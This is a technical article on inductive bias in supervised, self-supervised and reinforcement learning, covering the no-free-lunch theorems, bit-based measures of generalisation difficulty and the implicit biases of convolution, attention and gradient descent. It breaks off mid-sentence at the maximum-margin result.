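# Inductive bias in supervised, self-supervised and reinforcement learning, and its effect on generalisation

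## What an inductive bias is and why every learner needs one

In machine learning, a program, usually called a *learner*, works out a rule from examples that a person supplies. People then apply the rule to new inputs, and researchers call success on those inputs *generalisation*. Many different rules fit any finite set of examples but give different outputs for other inputs, so the examples alone cannot determine which rule the learner produces. Whatever else determines it is called the learner's *inductive bias*.

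The idea goes back to Tom Mitchell's 1980 paper, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Dietterich and Kong, in *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms*, give his definition of a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization" over another, apart from "strict consistency with the observed training instances". This broad definition covers deliberate choices, such as fitting only straight lines, and side effects that nobody thought of as assumptions, such as the order in which a program tries rules. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, propose a separate name, hyperparameter bias, for settings like the learning rate and the stopping point. Mitchell's definition already covers these, since each can change which rule a program learns from the same data.

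### Two other meanings of "bias"

Statisticians use "bias" for a kind of error. Suppose someone trains the same learner many times, each time on a fresh training set of the same size, and averages its predictions at a point x. The *statistical bias* at x is that average minus the true value. The *variance* is how much the individual predictions scatter around their average. Leaving aside noise in the data, the expected squared error is the bias squared plus the variance. Dietterich and Kong give the example of a learner that fits straight lines to a sine wave. Its inductive bias is the restriction to straight lines, which causes statistical bias because the average prediction misses the wave's bumps however often one redraws the data. If the true function were a straight line, the same inductive bias would cause no statistical bias.

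Dietterich and Kong tested C4.5, a program that builds decision trees (flowcharts of simple tests), on an artificial problem with six classes. It made 2,834 errors on average. Of these, 1,788 were systematic, meaning that most of the trained trees got the same point wrong, and variance accounted for the other 1,046. When they forced C4.5 to build only small trees, systematic errors rose to 4,281 and errors from variance fell to 195. The tighter inductive bias made the learner more consistent but much less accurate, because small trees suited this problem badly. On another problem, whose class boundaries a small tree could draw exactly, C4.5 averaged 17 errors, none of them systematic.

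*Social bias* is different again. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) defines it as weight for or against a person or group in a way that people usually consider unfair. It often enters through the data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes *historical bias*, where a variable in a dataset depends on a sensitive characteristic such as gender although in principle it should not. A learner that perfectly reproduces a bank's past loan decisions will also reproduce its loan officers' prejudices, even if nothing is wrong with the learner's inductive bias. These terms get muddled in practice, and the 2023 survey classes inductive bias under "statistical bias".

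### Eight inputs and three examples

A very small problem is enough to show why a learner needs a bias. Each input has three yes/no features, x1, x2 and x3, so there are 2³ = 8 possible inputs, from 000 to 111. A rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. (Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, use a problem of this size about bowls of oatmeal, which are hot or cold, bright or dull, reeking or not, and either tasty or not.)

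The learner now receives three training examples: 110→1, 101→0 and 011→0. Each one eliminates half of the remaining rules, reducing their number from 256 to 128, then 64, then 32. These 32 rules cover every way of assigning outputs to the five unseen inputs. For any of those inputs, such as 111, 16 of the rules output 1 and 16 output 0. A learner that treats all 32 rules alike can therefore reproduce the labels it was given but has no basis for predicting the others. A fourth example doesn't help, because the 16 rules that remain again split evenly on every input still unseen.

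Suppose instead that the learner considers only rules that pick some subset of the three features and output 1 exactly when every feature in the subset is 1. There are eight such subsets (the empty one gives the rule that always outputs 1), so this learner starts with 8 rules instead of 256. The example 110→1 leaves four of them: "always 1", "x1", "x2" and "x1 and x2". The example 101→0 removes "always 1" and "x1", and 011→0 removes "x2". Only "x1 and x2" remains, so the learner has a single prediction for every input.

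| Input | Training label | Rules that output 1, of the 32 that fit | "x1 and x2" | "x1 and x2 and not x3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | none | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | none | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | none | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | none | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | none | 16 | 1 | 0 |

A definite answer can still be wrong. If the true rule is "x1 and x2 and not x3", the learner fits all three examples but is wrong on 111. The training results don't reveal this mistake, because the training error is zero and only one candidate is left. More data can't correct it either, since none of the eight rules fits once the example 111→0 is added. *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (Utgoff and Mitchell, 1982) identified this as a fundamental difficulty for the learning programs of its day. Their designers fixed the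 language for stating concepts in advance, and if that language was unsuitable, the right concept might be impossible to state and therefore to learn.

### Removing rules and ranking them

The set of rules under consideration is the learner's *hypothesis space*. The "and" learner has a *restriction bias*, which removes rules from that space altogether. A *preference bias* ranks the rules and removes none, and many authors call it a soft bias. (The names vary a good deal. Dietterich and Kong write "absolute" and "relative" bias for the same pair, and older textbooks have "language" and "search" bias.)

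Riddle (1999) contrasts two classic algorithms, each with only one kind of bias. Candidate-Elimination works with a limited language of rules and keeps every rule in it that fits the data, so all of its bias comes from the limits of the language. ID3, which builds decision trees, can express any rule over its features. It searches from simple trees to complex ones and stops early, so all of its bias comes from the order of search. Most learners combine the two kinds. A learner that fits a linear function excludes every curve, and its procedure for tuning the coefficients adds a preference among the lines.

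In the three-feature problem, a learner with a preference bias could keep all 256 rules but try the eight "and" rules first. On the three training examples it still arrives at "x1 and x2" and makes the same mistake on 111. If 111→0 is then added to the training data, this learner can move on to other rules, which the restricted learner cannot do. Its next choice depends on how it ranks the remaining rules. If it next tries "and" rules that may contain "not", four of them fit: "not x3", "x1 and not x3", "x2 and not x3", and the true rule. A learner that prefers the fewest conditions picks "not x3" and is wrong on three of the four unseen inputs, while one that prefers the most conditions picks the true rule. Two more examples, 100→0 and 010→0, would eliminate the three wrong candidates. A preference bias therefore lets a learner recover from a bad assumption once the data contradict it, but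 until then the learner makes the same errors as the restricted one.

In practice, designers often write a preference as a penalty. The learner minimises its training error plus a penalty that is larger for rules lower in the ranking, and a restriction is the extreme case in which the penalty is infinite. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) fitted high-degree polynomials with a penalty on each term that grew with the square of its degree. On small samples, where the usual advice is to allow only low-degree polynomials because high-degree ones wiggle to fit every point, this learner did roughly as well as a low-degree polynomial or better. On large samples, the same learner did roughly as well as an unpenalised high-degree polynomial or better.

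They conclude that designers should generally use soft biases instead of restrictions, and Montana State University's *Chapter 3*, a set of course notes on decision trees, gives much the same advice. A correct restriction, however, reduces the amount of data a learner needs. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2000) describes a trade-off in which the hypothesis space must be large enough to contain a solution but small enough for a reasonable amount of data to identify it. He notes that the best space would contain only the right hypothesis, but finding that space is the original learning problem.

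### The no-free-lunch theorem

Could some cleverly chosen bias be right for every problem? In the 1990s the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved a set of results, now known as the no-free-lunch theorems, that seem to make the search for one hopeless. The simplest version runs as follows. Take a finite set of inputs and a target function f that labels each of them 0 or 1. A learner sees the labels of some of the inputs. Count its mistakes only on the others (its *off-training-set error*), and **assume that all target functions are equally likely**. Then for every learner and every training set that leaves something unseen,

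average off-training-set error = 1/2.

The proof is short. If all target functions are equally likely, each unseen input is equally likely to be labelled 0 or 1, whatever labels the learner has seen, so any prediction is right with probability 1/2.

If each of the 32 surviving rules in the earlier example is treated in turn as the truth, "x1 and x2" makes no mistakes on the five unseen inputs in 1 case, one mistake in 5 cases, two in 10, three in 10, four in 5 and five in 1. A learner that outputs the opposite of "x1 and x2" on every unseen input has the same counts, so both average 2.5 mistakes out of 5.

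Wolpert's favourite illustration is harder to swallow. In *cross-validation*, a standard way of choosing between learning algorithms, one holds back part of the training data and picks the algorithm that does best on it. "Anti-cross-validation" picks the one that does worst. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, shows that neither procedure is better than the other once one averages over all targets. (The result does depend on how one scores mistakes. Wolpert (1995) finds that for other measures, such as squared error, some algorithms are better than others before any assumption about the target.)

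The No Free Lunch theorems depend on the assumption that all targets are equally likely. Early critics, whose argument Sterkenburg and Grünwald retell, pointed out that this assumption makes learning impossible by definition, since no number of examples changes the odds on the next one. It is therefore unsurprising that all learners perform equally under it. Wolpert replied that the burden of justification lies with the user of an algorithm. Saying that the real world isn't uniform is not enough, because as many non-uniform distributions hurt a given algorithm as help it. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he adds that he used the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool, not as a claim about the world. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the distribution of problems it meets.

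Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this grants too much to Wolpert, and would have him justify the uniform distribution, or any other distribution over possible worlds, before anyone else has to justify theirs. They also point to a weaker statement that needs no averaging. For any learner that works from data alone, there is a problem on which it does badly and some other learner does well. The "and" learner is an example. If the truth is "x1 and x2 and not x3", it gets 111 wrong, and a learner that predicts the opposite for 111 gets it right. The weaker statement seems the one to keep, because it is enough to show that every learner that works from data alone has a bias and that no bias suits all problems, without implying that all biases are equally good.

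### How real problems differ from random ones

Goldblum and colleagues use data to challenge the uniform assumption. They use *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string. Almost all strings are incompressible in this sense. A uniformly random string of n bits has a program at least k bits shorter than itself with probability at most 2^(1−k), so a saving of even 100 bits practically never happens. If real labels were like uniformly random ones, nobody should be able to compress them.

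To test this, they used trained neural networks as compressors. If a network assigns probability p to the correct label, that label takes about −log₂ p bits to encode, which is very few when the network is confident and right. They then added the bits needed to encode the network and the decompression code. For most of the tabular datasets they tested, and for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs, the total was far smaller than the number of bits needed to write the labels down directly. For the image sets, the difference is large enough to rule out, with extremely high confidence, that the labels are uniformly random.

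Even if each field has its own kind of structure, a learner designed for one field can do well in another. Goldblum and colleagues took tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on the images. These networks are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which has no meaning in such a table, but they still did well. A theoretical bound based only on how compressible the trained networks were came close to their actual test error, and the paper attributes their success to a general preference for simple functions.

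They also argue that choosing a learner for each problem takes little insight. If a practitioner uses cross-validation to pick from 100 million models with 20,000 held-out examples, there is a more than 99% probability that the chosen model's accuracy on new data from the same source will be within 3.4 percentage points of its held-out accuracy. This is possible because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate models.

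This reply shows that uniformly random targets are not a fair model of the problems people work on. Its claim is that one particular soft bias happens to suit a great many problems, which does not show that a learner can do without a bias. The datasets are also a selected sample, since people rarely label data unless they expect the labels to depend on the inputs. And Wolpert can still ask why future problems should be compressible because past ones were. This is Hume's problem of induction, which compression experiments can't solve, though an engineer may reasonably proceed without a solution.

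### Three kinds of training signal

In *supervised learning*, the learner receives inputs paired with the correct outputs, as in the three-feature problem. Baxter lists the standard components: a set of inputs, a set of outputs, a probability distribution over input-output pairs, a loss function that compares each prediction with the correct output, and a hypothesis space. In his example of recognising one person's face, the inputs are images, the outputs are 1 for Mary and 0 for anyone else, and the hypothesis space is a class of neural networks.

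*Self-supervised learning* needs no human labels. The learner predicts one part of the data from another, for instance the next word of a text from the words before it, so the text itself contains the right answer. Training can use the same arithmetic as supervised learning. Since any text can serve as training data, the supply is enormous.

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the learner acts and receives a number, the *reward*, for the result. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, usually a probability distribution over the actions available in each situation. The reward scores the action the learner took but doesn't identify the one it should have taken. This hardly matters when there are only two possible actions, since a low reward for one implies that the other was right, but with a thousand, a low reward for one leaves 999 candidates. The policy also affects what data the learner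 gets, because the learner never observes the reward for an action it doesn't try.

Developers of large language models combine these signals in stages. *Pretraining* is the long first stage, mostly self-supervised prediction on a very large body of text. *Fine-tuning* is further training on narrower material, either with example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or with rewards. By Mitchell's definition, everything the model acquired in pretraining is inductive bias relative to the fine-tuning data, because it helps decide which rule the model ends up with and isn't in those data. Baxter studied an earlier, smaller version of this arrangement, in which a learner acquires its bias from related tasks. He describes an experiment in which a similarity measure trained on 400 Japanese characters was then used, unchanged, to learn 2,600 others.

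### Unseen inputs and out-of-distribution inputs

The *training distribution* is the probability distribution from which the training inputs come. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) generalisation is performance on inputs from a different distribution. An input can be new to the learner without being OOD. In the three-feature problem, suppose the training inputs come uniformly from all eight possibilities. Then 111 is merely missing from the sample so far, and 20 draws would include it with a probability of about 93%. But 110, 101 and 011 are also exactly the inputs with two 1s. If the training distribution contains only such inputs, 111 will never appear however many examples the learner sees, and its prediction for 111 will depend on its bias alone.

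Goldblum and colleagues distinguish failure on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs from the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns whole problems on which a learner does badly. A model can do very well on its problem and still fail on OOD inputs. Hellström and colleagues cite a comparison of six image datasets in common use at the time, in which the performance of object detectors fell by more than half on average when the test images came from a different dataset than the training images. They explain how this can happen with an example in which every training photograph of a snowmobile also contains snow. A classifier can then fit the data equally well by recognising either one, but if it relies on snow, it will go wrong with a snowmobile parked indoors.

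## Measuring how strong an inductive bias is

Researchers often call a learner's inductive bias "strong" or "weak", but "strong" can mean at least three things. It can refer to how *restrictive* the bias is (how many hypotheses it excludes) or how *informative* it is (how far it narrows the choice down to rules that work on new inputs). People sometimes also use it to mean that the bias is *correct*, so that the learner favours the true rule.

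One can work out how restrictive a bias is without knowing the true rule, but not whether it is informative or correct. In the three-feature problem, the three training examples are consistent with 32 rules, and the "and" learner chooses "x1 and x2". A contrary learner that outputs the opposite on all five unseen inputs also chooses a single rule, so the two are equally restrictive on these data. If the true rule is "x1 and x2", the "and" learner gets every input right, while the contrary learner gets all five unseen inputs wrong. If the true rule is "x1 and x2 and not x3", the "and" learner is just as restrictive as before but gets 111 wrong.

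Researchers often measure the strength of an inductive bias indirectly, by how much data a learner needs. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) calls this a clear signature of inductive bias, citing convolutional networks, which learn to classify images from less data than plain fully connected ones. A network's initial weights also contribute to its bias. When the experimenters gave different architectures starting weights learned from related tasks, the differences between the architectures shrank and in some cases disappeared. Every architecture failed badly on tasks far from the ones used to learn those weights. A bias that saves a lot of data on one family of tasks can therefore be useless on another.

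### A definition in bits

In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed measuring how hard it is to generalise on a task by how much inductive bias a learner needs on top of its training data. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, took a similar approach and expressed it as a probability. Draw a hypothesis at random from those that fit the training data. It generalises if its test error is no larger than some target ε. Then

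required bias = −log₂ P(test error ≤ ε, given that the hypothesis fits the training data).

With base-2 logarithms, the answer is in bits. If half of the hypotheses that fit the training data generalise, the task requires 1 bit of bias, and if one in 1,024 does, it requires 10 bits.

In the three-feature problem, suppose all rules are equally likely and the target is zero errors. One rule in 32 qualifies, so the task requires 5 bits. Each training example supplies one bit because it halves the number of surviving rules. The five missing labels would therefore supply exactly the 5 bits required.

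The same formula gives the bias that a particular model *supplies* if the target is the model's test error. When the true rule is "x1 and x2", the "and" learner makes no mistakes and supplies all 5 bits. When the true rule is "x1 and x2 and not x3", it makes one mistake on the five unseen inputs. Six of the 32 rules do at least as well, so it supplies −log₂(6/32), or about 2.4 bits.

When the true rule is "x1 and x2", the contrary learner is wrong on all five unseen inputs. Its bias supplies 0 bits, since every rule does at least as well. The formula has no negative values, so it can't distinguish a mildly unhelpful bias from a thoroughly misleading one. *Supervised Learning as Lossy Compression* (2026) proposes separate quantities for the mismatch between an algorithm's bias and its task, but leaves open how they relate to earlier measures.

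### Estimates for four tasks

The probability in the definition depends on how one draws the hypotheses. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (Boopathy, Yue and colleagues, 2024) makes this choice an explicit part of the formula and compares two hypothesis spaces. The *kernel space* is a very broad family of smooth functions, which can be pictured as sums of bell-shaped bumps. The *neural-network space* contains the functions that a fully connected network with nine layers of 512 units can compute.

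They estimated the required bias for four tasks. In the inverted pendulum task, the learner must output the force that keeps a pole upright. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 is the set of small photographs that Goldblum and colleagues used. In the Omniglot task, the learner sees five labelled images of handwritten characters and must match a sixth image to one of them.

| Task | Kernel space (bits) | Neural-network space (bits) | 2023 upper bound (bits) |
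|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 29 | 1.0 | 4.41 × 10⁹ |
| MNIST | 2568 | 37.6 | 1.48 × 10¹⁶ |
| CIFAR-10 | 2670 | 327.3 | 3.43 × 10³² |
| Omniglot | 2857 | 1925.6 | 1.79 × 10¹⁴⁵ |

On the pendulum task, 1.0 bit means that about half of the trained networks reach the target error. On MNIST, 37.6 bits means that about one in 200 billion does. (The targets differ between tasks, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.)

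Because bits are logarithmic, subtraction is the natural way to compare the two spaces. Moving from the kernel space to neural networks reduces the requirement by about 2,530 bits on MNIST, 2,343 on CIFAR-10 and 931 on Omniglot. Boopathy and colleagues conclude that using a neural network at all supplies much more bias than choosing a particular architecture. They attribute the smaller reduction on Omniglot to plain networks lacking a built-in assumption that the sixth image relates to its label in the same way as the five examples relate to theirs.

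### How far to trust the estimates

Nobody can find a one-in-200-billion event by drawing a few networks. Boopathy and colleagues therefore worked in three steps:

1. They drew hypotheses fitted to the training data: 100,000 from the kernel space and 100 from the neural-network space. For the networks, this meant training the same architecture 100 times with different random starting weights and orderings of the data.
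2. They measured each hypothesis's mean squared error on the test set and fitted a curve to the spread of errors.
3. They calculated how much of the area under the curve lies below the target error.

The curve comes from the chi-squared family, which describes sums of squared Gaussian variables. This choice is well justified in the kernel space, where the outputs are weighted sums with Gaussian random weights. It is less justified for networks trained by gradient descent (repeated small adjustments of the weights that reduce the training error), because the derivation doesn't directly apply to them.

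The estimate also depends on the far tail of the fitted curve, where there are no samples. The paper proves a bound on the estimation error, but one term in the bound is the largest mismatch, on a logarithmic scale, between the fitted curve and the true distribution, and 100 networks are too few to detect a mismatch that far into the tail. The ordering of the tasks seems more reliable than the individual figures, and the method isn't precise enough to justify the decimal place in 1925.6.

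Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, ran into a severe form of this problem. They estimated the probability that randomly drawn weights would behave almost exactly like one particular trained network. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, their estimate was one in 10 to the power of 360 million, or roughly 1.2 billion bits. This quantity differs from the required bias, which considers only networks that fit the training data and counts all of those that generalise. Their simplest estimator is correct on average, but a practical run will almost certainly give a probability that is millions of orders of magnitude too small. An improved version gives larger and therefore more accurate values, though they don't know how close these are to the truth.

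Their comparisons between networks were more reliable. They trained some image classifiers to do badly on held-out pictures while still fitting the training set. Both estimators gave these classifiers a lower probability than ordinary ones.

For small networks, researchers can study the spread of test results more directly. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) used networks in which each weight is either +1 or −1. Its algorithm moves randomly through the possible weight settings, increasingly avoiding combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, how strongly it avoids each one shows how many networks have those accuracies. Some runs took more than 600 hours, even with at most 600 training images.

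Pakman and colleagues found that a typical network that fitted all 30 MNIST training images scored 28.5% on the test set, while networks trained by gradient descent averaged 58.7%. With 600 images, the scores were 75.0% and 88.5%. Gradient descent therefore adds a bias beyond the architecture's, though in most of their experiments this advantage shrank as the data grew. The networks behind the 2024 estimates were trained by gradient descent, so the starting distribution already includes that bias, and the bits count only what a learner needs beyond it. Their results can't settle whether the chi-squared tail is right, because Pakman and colleagues mapped only a window of about ten percentage points around the most common test accuracy.

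### Why the 2023 bounds are so much larger

The correct digits for all 10,000 MNIST test images fit into about 33,000 bits. The 2023 bound for MNIST is about 10¹⁶ bits, so it measures something other than the information in the test labels.

Boopathy and colleagues modelled the inputs as points on spheres with m dimensions, where m is the number of independent ways in which the images vary. They estimated m at 14 for MNIST, 27 for CIFAR-10 and 48 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their hypothesis space contained every function on those spheres that doesn't fluctuate faster than a cutoff frequency M. The number of coefficients needed to describe one such function grows roughly as M to the power m. With M = 10, going from 14 to 27 dimensions multiplies that number by about 10¹³.

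A training example fixes only as many coefficients as the function has outputs, so almost all of them stay free. For a hypothesis to generalise, they require its free coefficients to lie close to those of the true function, which gives approximately

P ≈ (radius of the region close to the true function / radius of the whole space)^(number of free coefficients).

Taking the logarithm turns the exponent into a multiplier, so the required bias is the number of free coefficients times a modest factor. The required bias therefore grows exponentially with the dimension of the data and barely changes with more examples. By the paper's rough calculation, a learner without strong biases would need about 10¹⁵³ training images to generalise on ImageNet.

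The calculation gives an upper bound because it leaves out hypotheses that generalise even though their coefficients are far from the true ones. The 2024 method avoids this by estimating the probability directly, and its hypothesis spaces may also be narrower. The two papers used different versions of the pendulum and Omniglot tasks (the earlier Omniglot task had 20 characters to choose from instead of five).

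Boopathy and colleagues say they were looking for general trends rather than precise values. That caution is warranted, since their figures for ImageNet range from about 10⁴¹ to 2.81 × 10⁴³ bits.

### A less constrained model that supplies more bias

The 2023 paper also compares models on ImageNet by inserting their published error rates into the formula. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, provides 2.362 × 10⁴¹ bits of inductive bias, and ViT-H/14, a vision transformer, provides 2.461 × 10⁴¹, about 4% more. The transformer is arguably less constrained, since it builds in weaker assumptions about how an image's content relates to its position. Boopathy and colleagues take this as evidence that informativeness and restrictiveness differ, since a less constrained class of models can provide more useful bias if the extra freedom suits the task.

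The distinction is sound, but this comparison adds little evidence for it. Test accuracy is the only thing measured about each model, and under this formula the more accurate model always supplies more bias. Accuracy depends on everything that went into a model, including its size and any pretraining on other images, so the extra 4% can't be attributed to the transformer architecture alone. The scale is also hard to interpret, because a linear classifier, the weakest model on the list, gets 84% as many bits as the transformer.

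### The choice of hypothesis space

LeNet-5, a convolutional network from 1998, supplies about 9 × 10¹⁵ bits of inductive bias on MNIST according to the 2023 paper and 0.0 bits according to the 2024 paper. The figures differ because the papers compare it with different alternatives. In the 2024 paper the alternatives are trained neural networks, and typical ones already match the error assigned to LeNet-5, so the formula gives 0.0 bits. That paper also converts published accuracies into squared errors by taking one minus the accuracy, a rough conversion that may account for some of its zeros. A number of bits therefore means little unless one also states the hypothesis space and how hypotheses are drawn from it.

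In the 2023 paper, ImageNet requires 3.55 × 10⁴¹ bits of inductive bias. This figure stays the same if one replaces the correct labelling with a random function from the same hypothesis space, or with a function that always outputs zero, as long as the hypothesis space is unchanged. A uniform distribution over such a large space gives a simple function no more weight than a random one, so the trivial task is rated as hard as the real one.

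Goldblum and colleagues used compression to show that real labels are far from uniformly random. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes a related point about starting distributions, arguing that in any realistic evolutionary setting, functions that simple circuits can compute would turn up more often than others. It adds that one can describe any distribution over hypotheses as a simplicity bias, by giving the likeliest hypotheses the shortest codes. If so, no starting distribution is neutral, and the formula for the required bias gives only the bias needed beyond what the chosen distribution already contains.

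### Control tasks and reinforcement learning

Boopathy and colleagues also applied the 2023 method to Reacher, Hopper and Half-Cheetah, three standard reinforcement learning tasks in which an agent moves a simulated body. The difficulties of these tasks cover a range comparable to that of the image classification tasks. Tasks in which the agent sees only part of the relevant information require much more bias than fully observed ones. In a noisy version of a pole-balancing task, the agent may need several observations to choose well. At the assumed resolution, each additional observation multiplies the required bias by tens of millions.

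The figures describe how strong a bias the tasks require, so they do not show that reinforcement learning algorithms and supervised ones have equally strong biases. The calculation treats a control task as a function from observations to the best action, and its formula does not include reward. The pendulum task in the 2024 paper is supervised learning, because the learner receives 10,000 states together with the correct force for each. That force is a linear function of the pole's angle and speed.

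An RL learner's policy also determines what data it gets. Two agents with the same hypothesis space may explore differently, so one visits informative states and the other never does. The formula takes the training data as given, so it leaves out this part of an agent's bias. Boopathy and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't capture the trade-off between trying new actions and repeating ones that have worked. They argue that this matters little for the difficulty of generalising, since different policies produce different training and test distributions. That is reasonable when measuring how hard it is to generalise from a fixed set of experiences, but it doesn't help with comparing learning methods, because choosing the experiences is part of what an RL method does.

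### What a single number leaves out

This measure uses a model's test error to calculate how much inductive bias the model supplies. A model that generalises better therefore has more inductive bias by definition, so the bias can't explain the better generalisation. Testing whether a stronger bias causes better generalisation requires a measure that doesn't use the test results, such as the number of hypotheses excluded or the size of a penalty.

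A measurement in bits also doesn't show what produces the bias. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, instead look for an explicit penalty that would have had the same effect as some feature of the training procedure. Suppose a model has one weight w and a training loss of ½(w − 3)², and training stops early, at w = 2. The slope of the loss there is −1, so training further on the loss alone would increase w. A penalty of (λ/2)w² has a slope of 2λ there, and the two slopes cancel if λ = 0.5. Stopping early therefore gives the same weight as training to the end with a penalty of that strength.

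In larger networks there is one such equation for every weight, and the method searches for the penalty that comes closest to satisfying all of them. Rudoler and colleagues recovered penalties they had built in themselves, as well as the one that theory predicts for early stopping. They then applied the method to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The method doesn't require test data, and its result describes the kind of bias as well as its strength. However, the researcher has to guess the form of the penalty beforehand, and even a close match doesn't guarantee that retraining with the penalty would produce the same model. The method also applies only to features that one can remove from the training procedure, so it can't measure a network's total inductive bias.

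## The biases of neural networks and gradient descent, common to all three paradigms

Developers can use the same architecture and the same form of gradient descent to train networks that classify photographs, predict the next word or control a robot. Both the architecture and gradient descent bias a network, whatever training signal it receives. If a supervised learner and a reinforcement learner also differ in architecture, that difference alone may explain why they generalise differently.

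### What convolution and attention assume

A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output. A layer that turns a 32 × 32 greyscale image into another 32 × 32 grid therefore needs 1,024 × 1,024 weights, just over a million. A convolutional layer assumes *locality*: each output depends only on a small patch of the image around the same position. With 3 × 3 patches, this leaves about 9,200 weights. The layer also assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, so it applies the same nine weights, called a *filter*, at every position.

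Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes a convolutional network as a fully connected one with some weights removed and others forced to be equal. This is a restriction bias because, away from the edges, no choice of a 3×3 filter's nine weights lets the layer treat the top left of the image differently from the bottom right. Shifting the image therefore shifts the output (*translation equivariance*).

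Transformers use *attention* instead. The network cuts its input into pieces, such as words or image patches, and computes three vectors for each piece i: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The output for piece i is a weighted average of all the values, in which vⱼ gets more weight the better qᵢ matches kⱼ. Attention shares convolution's assumption that the same weights suit every position, but it doesn't assume locality, because a distant piece can count as much as a neighbour. It doesn't assume an order either, so unless the designer adds information about position, shuffling the pieces only shuffles the outputs in the same way.

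A transformer must learn from data much of what a convolutional network assumes about images. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the vision transformer and found it a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size after training on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. It matched or beat them after pretraining on 14 million to 300 million images. The convolutional network's assumption of locality, that nearby pixels are related, seems to have helped mainly when data were scarce. But it didn't become a handicap with more data. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues pretrained convolutional networks on about four billion images and matched transformers that had used similar amounts of computing.

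Trained transformers can be more translation equivariant than convolutional networks, according to work that Wilson cites. This is possible because coarse sampling of the image introduces distortions that keep convolutional networks from being perfectly equivariant in practice.

### Gradient descent from zero

Gradient descent has a bias of its own, which is easiest to see in a linear model with more weights than examples. Suppose a model has two weights and one training example, with input (1, 2) and correct output 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2), so the training loss ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)² is zero for all of them.

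The gradient of this loss is the error, w₁ + 2w₂ − 5, times the input (1, 2). Each step therefore moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). From (0, 0), with a step size of 0.1, the first steps are:

| Step | Weights | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | −5 |
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 | (0.75, 1.5) | 3.75 | −1.25 |
| 3 | (0.875, 1.75) | 4.375 | −0.625 |

The error halves each time and the weights approach (1, 2). This is the *minimum-norm* solution, the one closest to zero. Its squared length is 5, compared with 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0). The solution that gradient descent reaches depends on the starting point. Initial weights of (2, −1) also predict 0, so gradient descent takes the same steps from there and ends at (3, 1).

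For the general case, write the n training inputs as the rows of a matrix A, with more weights than rows, and the correct outputs as y. The update in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), without any penalty, is

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − 2h Aᵀ(A wₖ − y),

where h is the step size. If h is small enough for the process to converge to a perfect fit, the argument has three steps:

1. Each update is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Starting from zero, the weights always remain such a sum.
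2. Only one perfect solution w* has this form. If there were two, their difference z would also be a weighted sum of the training inputs. But both solutions make the same predictions on those inputs, so Az = 0. That makes z perpendicular to every training input, hence to itself, and so z = 0.
3. Any other perfect solution is w* + z, with z perpendicular to w*. By Pythagoras, its squared length is |w*|² + |z|², which is larger.

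*On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) builds its analysis on the first two of these facts. Researchers call an effect like this an *implicit bias* because the loss contains no explicit preference for small weights. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* shows that adding such a preference gives almost the same result. With a small penalty λ on the squared weights, gradient descent from any starting point gets to within a distance of order λ of the minimum-norm solution.

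The solution gradient descent finds also depends on how the model is parameterised. *High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Implicit Regularization* (2019) replaces each weight with a product of two numbers and starts both close to zero. The model can still express the same functions, but under suitable conditions gradient descent now approaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which tends to have many zeros. In the example above, that solution is (0, 2.5).

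Either preference may not suit the problem. For example, if the true weights are (3, 1), the minimum-norm solution predicts 1 instead of 3 for the input (1, 0). *Minimum weight norm models do not always generalize well for over-parameterized problems* (2018) makes this point more generally.

### The maximum-margin result

Classifiers usually train on a different loss, for which no finite set of weights is best. Suppose a linear classifier labels an input x by the sign of w·x, and some w gets every training example right. Doubling w leaves all the labels unchanged but makes the classifier more confident, which lowers the logistic loss. The weights therefore grow without limit during training, and only their direction can converge.

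Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which direction that is. Give the two classes the labels y = +1 and y = −1. For any such dataset, any starting point and a small enough step size, the weights after t steps are

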